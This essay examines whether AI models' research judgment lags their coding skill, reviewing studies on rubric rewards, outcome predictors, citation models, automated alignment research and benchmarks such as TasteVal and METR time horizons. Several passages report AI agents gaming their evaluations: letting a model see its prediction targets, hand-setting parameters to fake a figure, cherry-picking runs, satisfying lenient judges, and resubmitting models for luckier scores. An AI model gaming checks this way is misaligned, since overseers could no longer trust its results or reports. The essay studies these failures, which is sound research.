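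Old examples of research judgment may lose value too. *Research is exploration*, an essay on how researchers learn, argues that taste goes out of date as a field changes, because it comes from experience with earlier experiments. An experiment that was a good choice in 2019 might be a poor one now, whereas a bug report from that year can still make a good training task.

### Does taste come from pretraining?

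Greenblatt offers a broader explanation for why judgment lags. He thinks a model's taste comes mostly from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and from reinforcement learning in the same domain, because taste doesn't currently carry over well between domains. Where companies do little reinforcement learning, taste has to improve through pretraining, which he thinks improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

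He presents this as one possible story, and the ratio is his own rough guess. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some indirect support. On three of the four measures of progress it examines, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Companies began using much more reinforcement learning at about the time reasoning models appeared, so the slower trend is a rough stand-in for progress from pretraining, though companies also began letting models use more computing power per answer. The three measures cover mainly math and programming, so they don't show how quickly taste improves.

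Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. WeirdML is a set of machine learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A program scores the submissions, so being easy to check wasn't enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't focused their training on this kind of problem, which fits Greenblatt's view that reinforcement learning helps mainly in the domain where companies apply it.

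The study of predicted research outcomes is closer to a test of taste. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, did no better than guessing, even when it could search for relevant papers. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, was right 77% of the time with the same search tool after training on the 6,000 pairs. o3's general reasoning skill evidently didn't give it this judgment, as Greenblatt would expect. But the result also suggests that taste can sometimes improve without better pretraining, since a few thousand relevant examples greatly improved an existing model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using public leaderboards to determine which idea won.

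Both studies cover a narrow part of research judgment. The model compares two ideas already written down, and the winner is the one that does better on a benchmark. The model doesn't have to think of a third idea, notice a bad benchmark, or decide when to give up.

Greenblatt's explanation is also hard to refute, because much of what a model learns in any domain comes from pretraining and from reinforcement learning in that domain. Evidence against it would have to show that training on something else, such as large software projects, also improves a model's research choices. Even if he is right about where taste comes from, judgment may not lag for long. He expected pretraining to advance especially fast in 2026 and thought poor judgment might improve quickly as a result.

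### Research that is cheap to check

Some research decisions avoid most of these obstacles, and some coding faces them too. Greenblatt's examples include trying different prompts on a good, inexpensive benchmark, which takes some judgment but gives a quick answer. Making a full-scale training run more efficient is engineering, but checking that the faster version produces an equally good model takes expensive experiments. The table sorts some of the work in AI research by how hard it is to check.

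| | Cheap to check | Expensive or slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification | Making a full-scale training run more efficient |
| Judgment | Choosing which prompts to try on an inexpensive benchmark | Choosing a research direction for the next year |

Greenblatt isn't sure whether building new training tasks counts as work that is easy or hard to check. A program can confirm that a task runs, but it is harder to tell whether the task teaches the model anything useful or how much harm a flawed task does.

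In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues tried training a model on research that is cheap to check. One AI model proposed ideas in ordinary language, another wrote the code, and a cluster of chips ran the experiments. One of the two research problems was to improve the training of a small language model, with each training run fixed at 25 minutes on eight chips. At $2 per chip-hour, testing an idea would cost about $7. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same setup, reports that scoring a batch of ideas for this problem took 1,024 chips running in parallel, enough to test 128 ideas at once.

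Reinforcement learning raised the average score of the ideas but not the score of the best one. The model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. A company wants a higher average for code, since each user needs a patch that works. In research, however, one excellent idea can be worth more than a hundred decent ones. Suppose every idea from one model gains one point, while a second model's ideas gain 15 points one time in 20 and nothing otherwise. The first model has the higher average, but a laboratory that can test a hundred ideas and keep the best would much prefer the second.

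Si and colleagues did better with a search that didn't change the model's parameters but showed the model the results of earlier ideas so it could build on them. The search cut the time to train the small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. On the other problem, improving a small model's math, the search reached 69.4% accuracy, slightly above the best result from students in a Stanford course.

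A clear metric can also lead to reward hacking. During development, some of the AI's ideas changed the small model so that it could see the words it had to predict, and Si and colleagues had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, on an automated research system for robot navigation, describes a less obvious failure, in which such systems tend to drift toward small improvements in their metric and away from testing the hypothesis that motivated the experiment.

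Anthropic had its agents study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, using a version of the problem in which a program could score the outcome. The agents reward hacked in ways the company hadn't anticipated. Anthropic still concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical, and that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. Designing those metrics takes research judgment, and it is one of the harder parts of that judgment to score, because a flaw in a metric may show up only after agents have spent weeks optimizing it.

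## Ways to train research judgment anyway

Research judgment could still stay close behind coding skill if companies find good enough substitutes for the missing scores. Researchers have tried grades from another AI model, the results of past experiments, the reception of past papers, and benchmarks that stand in for a research goal. Each has produced measurable gains, but there is dispute over how much those gains reflect better research judgment.

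### Rubric rewards and the Faraday model

Where no program can check the outcome, a second model can grade the work against written criteria. For a medical question, these criteria, called a rubric, might list facts a good answer should include and dangerous advice it should avoid, each with a weight. The grading model, or judge, checks which criteria the answer meets, and the weighted share it meets is the score, called a rubric reward. Training then works as it does for code, with GRPO comparing several attempts at the same question.

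*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, a model trained with rubric rewards. Faraday plans experiments and leaves the programming to a separate coding agent. It has 27 billion parameters. The coding agent is OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which has about 5 trillion parameters by one estimate. Because the coding agent does the programming, any improvement from training Faraday should come mostly from better decisions about what to program.

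Faraday trained on a set of tasks called Replica. Each task is a published paper with one results figure removed, and the agent has one hour on one-seventh of a high-end AI chip to regenerate the figure by running experiments. Many of the original experiments needed far more time or computing power, so the agent has to decide what to shrink without losing the point of the figure. Replica has 310 tasks from 100 papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers published between 1990 and 2026, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

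A program can't score these attempts, because a good small-scale version may look quite different from the original figure. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, which keeps the rubric on the paper's claims and away from details such as axis ranges. The rubric covers five things:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- whether it supports the paper's claim
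- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing power
- whether the agent followed the rules

A GPT-5.5 agent then has ten minutes to inspect the attempt. It can look at the original figure, read the log and rerun the code, and it scores each item from 0 to 1. In later stages of training, the reward is the average of three gradings.

In those stages the judge also estimated how much each step contributed to the result, whereas standard GRPO credits every step equally. When Falck and colleagues removed the step-by-step estimates from a late version of Faraday, training collapsed after about 50 updates.

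Shrinking the experiments also makes them cheap. Faraday's training used roughly 50,000 attempts. If every attempt had run to its time limit, the experiments would have taken about 5,300 hours on a full chip, which would cost about $11,000 at $2 an hour. The coding agent, the judge and the updates would add to that.

Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks, according to the judge's scores. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same small model with the same coding agent had done worse than either. Better instructions didn't close the gap, since GPT-5.5 improved very little after 24 rounds of automatic changes to its prompt.

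Some of the differences look like research judgment. One task required training a small network to produce a regular rhythm, and at first the network didn't learn. Faraday's coding agent started setting the network's parameters by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing anything. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed its network toward the desired output with special starting values and extra training targets, then picked a version that happened to show the right result. Such examples aren't typical, because Falck and colleagues found them by looking where Faraday's lead was largest.

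The main weakness of this evidence is that the same judge supplied the reward and measured the gains. To check the judge, Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts at ten tasks, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.30 between two experts and 0.19 between the judge and the experts. The judge had disagreed with a simpler judge on these tasks, so they were probably harder to rank than most. A second study included only cases where the judge had given Faraday a clear lead. Experts who didn't know which system had made which attempt ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of the 41 cases. This suggests that experts usually agree with the judge when the lead is large, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer Faraday on average.

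Replication also gives a judge an original result to compare against, which new research lacks. The original paper already supplies the question and usually most of the method. Falck and colleagues regard replication as a first step toward original work, much as many human researchers begin by reproducing known results. They tried 20 variations on published figures, changing either the dataset or the claim, and Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19. However, nobody had compared the judge with human experts on such tasks.

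### When a model learns to please its judge

A model that trains against a judge for long enough may learn the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with medical and science questions. They trained a small model against either a weak judge or a strong one, and had a panel of three frontier models grade the same answers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

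With the weak judge, the panel rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without improving its answers. The judge's typical mistakes were giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for an answer on the right topic that never made the required claim. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

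Even the strong judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Graders who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which favors longer answers.

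*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern: the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores rose together at first, then diverged. It partly remedies this by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model has no fixed list to aim at. For research ideas, *TIGER* (2026) warns that a learned reward may favor polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments nobody ran.

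Faraday's judge should be harder to fool than a judge of medical answers, because it can rerun the code. A proposal for a new project has no code to rerun, so the judge has only the text. Rubric rewards therefore look more promising for carrying out and interpreting experiments than for choosing which ones to fund.

### Learning from how experiments turned out

Training on actual results avoids the problem of persuasive writing. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, a version of GPT-4.1 picked the better of two published ideas 77% of the time. It was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects, whose results it couldn't have seen.

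The AI system beat human experts by only a small margin. Groups of five experts voted on 45 pairs and were right on 22, no better than chance, while the AI system was right on 29. The result suggests that experts are easy to beat at this task, at least when they spend about nine minutes on each pair.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* got similar accuracy from a model with only 8 billion parameters. The model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

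Such a predictor could be useful even though it is often wrong. Suppose a laboratory has eight ideas, can test only one, and holds a knockout tournament in which the predictor picks the winner of each pair. If the predictor is right 77% of the time, the best idea wins all three of its rounds with probability 0.77³, or about 46%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The real figure would probably be lower because late rounds compare ideas of similar quality, and the small model was right on only 71% of the closest pairs, compared with about 85% of the others. Nobody has yet shown that filtering ideas with the predictor speeds up a real project.

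The predictors also can't explain their predictions very well. GPT-4.1 reached 77% when trained on outcomes alone, but only 48% when trained to write out its reasoning first. During reinforcement learning, one version of the small model stopped giving reasons at all. Another drifted into giving shallow ones, such as that an idea was "more recent", though the descriptions had no dates. A laboratory doesn't need good explanations to filter ideas, but they would help it work out how to fix a promising idea that failed.

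Relying on a predictor can also hide some of its mistakes. *rTaste* (2026) points out that some systems run only their best-supported hypotheses in full, so nobody tests their predictions about the rest. A laboratory that worked this way would learn when its predictor had rated an idea too highly, but not when the predictor had rejected a good one. To find out, the laboratory would have to spend some of its budget testing ideas that the predictor rated poorly.

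A company's records usually show the outcome of only one choice per decision, but AI agents generate some of the missing comparisons in their ordinary work. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected "decision forks", points where two attempts at the same task shared the same history and then diverged. If one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the fork shows which choice was better. Other forks came from single attempts in which the agent gave up one approach and succeeded with another.

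Pan and colleagues turned 502 forks into questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from machine learning research. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 59.7%, and guessing would again score 25%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the fork, but only 21.0% when it would take substantial later work to reveal the answer. More time to reason didn't help on those harder forks for the two models that Pan and colleagues tested. Perhaps nobody could have known some of those answers in advance.

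Pan and colleagues then used forks for training. A teacher model, told which direction had won, explained why it was better, and a student model learned to reason the same way without being told the winner. The student made better choices on new tasks and completed more of the held-out software benchmark tasks. This is good evidence that companies can train some kinds of judgment from records they already have. But the method keeps only forks with a clear winner, about 11% of the candidates, and the attempts were short. Researchers choosing a direction for the next year rarely have two otherwise identical attempts to compare.

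### Learning from how papers were received

Citations provide a rough score for the choice of research question, which most of the other methods leave out. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best model, with 30 billion parameters, was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4. It did as well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended, and it could predict which of two papers had received better scores from peer reviewers.

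A model could do well at this by learning only which researchers are famous. To test for that, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member, and the gains from training remained. Still, papers also get cited because their topics are fashionable or their tools are convenient. Much of the research inside AI companies never becomes a paper, and an experiment that prevents a bad training run may get no citations. Abstracts also usually report findings, so the model was judging finished research, whereas a laboratory has to choose projects before it has results.

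Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation model as a judge to train an idea generator. The generator proposed several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. Three other language models preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. But when they repeated the training with a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement over an even 50% didn't depend on citation data. It may partly reflect a style that language models rate highly, and the experiment can't rule that out because nobody carried out any of the ideas.

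### Turning a research problem into a metric

Another approach is to make research easier to check. People choose a goal and build benchmarks that measure progress toward it, and AI agents try one method after another to raise the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

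Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

score = (result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that scored 0.4 on each of three benchmarks would get 0.4 overall. One that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would get 0, although its ordinary average is 0.6. So the agents couldn't succeed by exploiting one or two benchmarks and ignoring the rest.

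For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate program rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

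For all ten problems, the winning method also improved the model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Methods chosen partly for their results on that benchmark also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimizing for a single benchmark produced no methods that generalized.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

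This wasn't a fair contest of taste, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as one. The researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods they had tested. A second experiment is better evidence about judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs with an idea from an experienced researcher and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage.

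One explanation is that taste matters less when each trial takes little time and compute. Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas work very well. After 150 tries, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work 6% of the time, needs about 50 tries for the same chance. At 30 minutes per try, that saves about two days on one chip. If each try cost $200,000, it would save $20 million. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence of how well they would choose among expensive experiments. Their ideas were also fairly uniform. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier research.

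Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They warn that a model more focused on its reward might behave worse. In an early test closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model reached 65% on a behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

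People still made the hardest choice, which was to decide which ten problems mattered and which benchmarks measured them. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the result as a division of labor. If a new model misbehaves in a way nobody anticipated, no benchmark exists and the agents have nothing to optimize. Other failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and testing a fix for those would take much longer than 30 minutes.

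Many tests of research taste have a similar gap. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing power a model needs to match an expert's result, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. This separates taste from coding, but the model doesn't choose the research problem. *rTaste* leaves more to the agents by giving them a published paper and having them choose what to test.

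### From checkable work to the rest

Companies wouldn't need a good score for every research decision if skills learned on scored tasks carried over to unscored ones. Greenblatt thinks taste currently carries over poorly between domains, and later evidence is mixed. Faraday trained on machine learning papers and improved on papers about weather and chemistry. Training on computer science papers alone raised the score of Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 76.4% on papers from all fields. The small model that predicted benchmark winners beat GPT-5 by 16 points in language processing, the field it trained on, but its best version led by only about three points in other fields, 49% to 46%.

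In all three cases the field changed but the kind of task stayed the same. Nobody has shown that a model trained to predict benchmark winners gets better at setting a research agenda. That would be hard to show, because measuring the improvement requires a way to score research agendas, and the lack of one is what makes research judgment hard to train.

A task can also look impossible to score only because current models are so bad at it. In one informal test, a researcher asked twelve models, released over several years, to reproduce a 2018 AI safety experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels at a time to a judge. A correct version had to meet 14 requirements. If an attempt counted only when the whole experiment worked, nearly every model before GPT-5 failed, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Counting how many requirements each attempt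 met showed steady progress from GPT-3.5 onward. Some later attempts were nearly right, with errors as small as a missing minus sign that made the two programs cooperate instead of compete. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

In 2023, reinforcement learning on this task would have been nearly useless, because the attempts were so far from correct that most would have scored about the same even against the list of requirements. A few years later, the same list could be used to rank them. Some kinds of research judgment that look untrainable now may also become trainable, and people who notice only finished successes might see little progress until shortly before the models become useful. However, this was a single task, and someone could write the list because the answer was known. No one has a comparable list for a good research direction.

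Results in mathematics are evidence that work in a checkable field can lead to original ideas. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. In the company's AlphaEvolve system, language models propose programs and an automatic check scores them. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm is applied twice. Falck and colleagues count AlphaEvolve among the cases where raising a score took a valuable new insight, but they argue that discoveries made this way tend not to generalize.

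Nobody could have found these ideas by looking them up. A long proof also takes many decisions about which approach to try, which intermediate result to aim for and when to give up, and the proof checker doesn't score any of them directly. So a model can make these decisions well in a field where a program checks only the finished product. The Olympiad result can't show how much of that ability came from training on checkable problems, because AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model.

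Here too, people mostly chose the problems. The Olympiad's organizers set its problems, and mathematicians had spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply matrices. This may limit AI companies less than it sounds, because much of their research also has an agreed goal, such as training an equally good model for less money. For that work, the larger difference from mathematics is that results are harder to check. A correct proof stays correct, and a computer can confirm it without training a model, whereas a cheaper training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one. The company has to pay for the large run to find out.

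## What tests and company data show about the order

In November 2026, METR published results for both coding and judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) revised the suite of tasks behind METR's time horizons. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Two weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

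The trend continued on tasks with a clear right answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. In 2025, GPT-5 could finish tasks that take a person just over two hours.

The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Coding skill doesn't help much here, because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, find a task that requires it, and foresee how a model might pass without it. In the other,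 models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That test probably uses the same dataset of rated conceptual arguments on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

The models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. If METR's rating is right, the bar must be lower than what its own staff would find useful. By either account the models improved a lot in a year, but nobody knows how long they will take to get from borderline to useful.

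The time horizons are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The old suite had too few tasks that such a model couldn't do, and METR had to guess how long people would need for many of the longest ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. None of the variations it tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, so the speed of progress on these tasks is much more certain than the horizons.

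The difficulty of multiplying the time horizon by a given factor also depends on its starting length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

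### Picking the better proposal

Anthropic's TASTE, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests judgment without coding. A model only has to pick the better of two safety proposals. In August 2026, the best model matched the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, below the 77% estimated for a human researcher.

With so few pairs, luck matters a good deal. The standard error of the 60% is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

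or about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 70% and just includes the 50% that guessing would score. Reporting the best of several models also flatters the result. If ten models all guessed independently, the best of them would score about 58% on average. The gap between the models and people is on firmer ground, because 77% is more than three standard errors above 60%.

Even a model with perfect taste wouldn't score 100%, because some of the labels must be wrong. If the labels and an individual researcher were each right 87% of the time and erred independently, they would agree on about 77% of pairs, and a model that was always right would match 87% of the labels.

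In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A below-chance score could plausibly be due to guessing unless it is under about 40%, so the rerun is weak evidence that taste got worse. But there is no sign in the results that models agree more with safety researchers as they get better at coding.

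Experts can be wrong too, so a low score on TASTE may just mean that a model's taste differs from theirs. Only the results of the proposed research could show whose taste is better.

*TastyBench* uses citations instead of expert opinion. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. Models then compared short descriptions of the papers' main ideas, two at a time, and their choices produced a second ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the citation ranking, and longer summaries hardly helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, where 1 would be perfect.

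No people attempted the same ranking, so we can't tell from this result whether the models were worse than researchers. The sample is also small enough that a random ranking of the 38 papers would have a correlation stronger than 0.3, positive or negative, about one time in 15. And the papers were hard to rank because they were all on one narrow subject. GPT-5.4 was right about four times in five in Tong and colleagues' study, where the gaps in citations were much larger.

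### Proposing experiments and ranking them

Researchers have to come up with options as well as choose among them. *rTaste* tested both in October 2026. Six models each read seven language-processing papers published in roughly the previous two months. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments, set a threshold for each result to pass, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents.

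A separate AI agent then ran every experiment, including those ranked last, with up to 45 minutes on one chip. Three AI models judged the results without knowing which model had proposed what. They rated 194 of the 415 proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

The models were better at producing experiments than at choosing among them. A model's top choice of its five experiments matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would, but *rTaste* found no evidence that it did so more often than the first experiment the model wrote. Models may tend to write their best idea first. Each model's forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy that saw only the paper and the five proposals, so its literature search and work with the code didn't noticeably improve its predictions. With only seven papers,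 the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The proposals also overlapped a lot. About 44% appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four strongest models all proposed the same experiment first, both when working alone and in teams. A company that ran a thousand such agents would therefore get many duplicate ideas.

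A company that rewarded agents simply for passing their own thresholds would have favored less demanding experiments. Results passed their thresholds in 52% of the sound experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but in only 25% of those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The OpenAI models usually set a stricter test, requiring the edge of a confidence interval, not just the central estimate, to pass the threshold. The OpenAI models also proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

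*rTaste* has no human comparison either, and all its judges were AI models. But its agents at least choose the research question, while ResearchGym and similar benchmarks give agents a problem taken from recent or unpublished work.

### Designing experiments with a score in view

*TasteVal* provides the best evidence against a long lag. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 did all the coding. For comparison, they recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each problem, with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on one chip as the models. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

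If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that on average it matched the best expert with less than half the computing power. A run by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a run by an expert, including salary.

Splitting the work between two agents didn't seem to distort the results. When Claude Opus 4.8 did both the design and the coding, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the work was split.

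How fast models are improving depends a great deal on what one measures, even within this benchmark:

| What *TasteVal* measures | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | Doubled every 14.0 months |
| Compute multiplier since December 2025 | Has doubled every 3.0 months |
| Final score relative to the expert's | Has doubled every 14.6 months throughout |
| Predicting an experiment's result in advance | On course to close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast by October 2030 |

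The first three rows describe the same runs. Progress within a run usually slows, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's score many hours earlier. A laboratory that wants a known improvement sooner would care about the compute multiplier, while one that wants a result no person could get would care more about the final score.

The last row comes from a separate test, in which models saw a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones, then predicted the new score. This skill is the part of taste that saves the most money, since nobody has to run an experiment whose result they can predict, but models have been improving at it slowly. Seeing the result of each experiment before choosing the next one therefore probably helped the models a lot in the main test, much as running tests helps coding agents.

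Jaffe and Sherburn also found weaknesses in how models interpret their results. The strongest human experts began by running the same experiment twice to measure how much the scores varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to make several changes at once, whereas people usually made one at a time. Rewarding only the final score would do little to teach models to repeat experiments or test changes separately.

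An AI reviewer sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with an important component that was new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either, so originality doesn't distinguish models from experts on these tasks. Inventing such a component may take longer than 40 hours on a single chip.

The tasks favor AI in other ways. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, one chip is enough, and the models don't pick the research problem. *TasteVal* shows that AI can already match experts at designing small experiments toward a clear goal, which is a substantial part of the judgment a researcher uses in a normal week.

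### Success rates inside OpenAI

The most detailed public figures on ordinary research work come from OpenAI. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task that researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention.

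The second report, *The jagged frontier*, followed in November. In it, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Agents that succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. He estimated models' METR-style horizons from their scores on a general index of AI capabilities. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best model of September, he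 estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal one, which would make the internal horizon about 12 minutes.

Greenblatt had estimated that the horizon on typical company work was a half to a third of METR's figure. The gap appears much wider in these numbers, but part of it may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. A benchmark's designers remove tasks that turn out to be impossible, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or speed up code that can't be made any faster. If a quarter of real requests were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon.

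OpenAI's September report also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with greater use of coding agents, but the company's computing power also grew significantly. If computing power per researcher and experiments per researcher had both grown by half, for example, the extra chips alone could explain the increase. The count also doesn't measure quality. Easier coding makes pointless experiments easier to run too, so a team with average taste might run many more experiments of lower value.

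### What the 25% does to the claim that coding comes first

Agents fail three times out of four at what Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls complex inference coding. Inference means running a finished model, and the code for it spreads the model across many chips and answers many users at once. Agents fail even though this seems like an ordinary coding task with a checkable result. A program can compare the new version's output with the old one's and time how long it takes.

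There are several possible reasons. A realistic test needs the same hardware and traffic as the live service, which makes it slow and expensive. Some faults appear only under rare combinations of requests. The code is probably well optimized already, and Greenblatt's agents made much less progress on a problem that people had already worked hard on. OpenAI's researchers may also save agents for the parts of this work that they themselves find hardest.

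Monitoring a training run, by contrast, depends partly on judgment. If all coding skills came first, the 79% and the 25% would probably be reversed.

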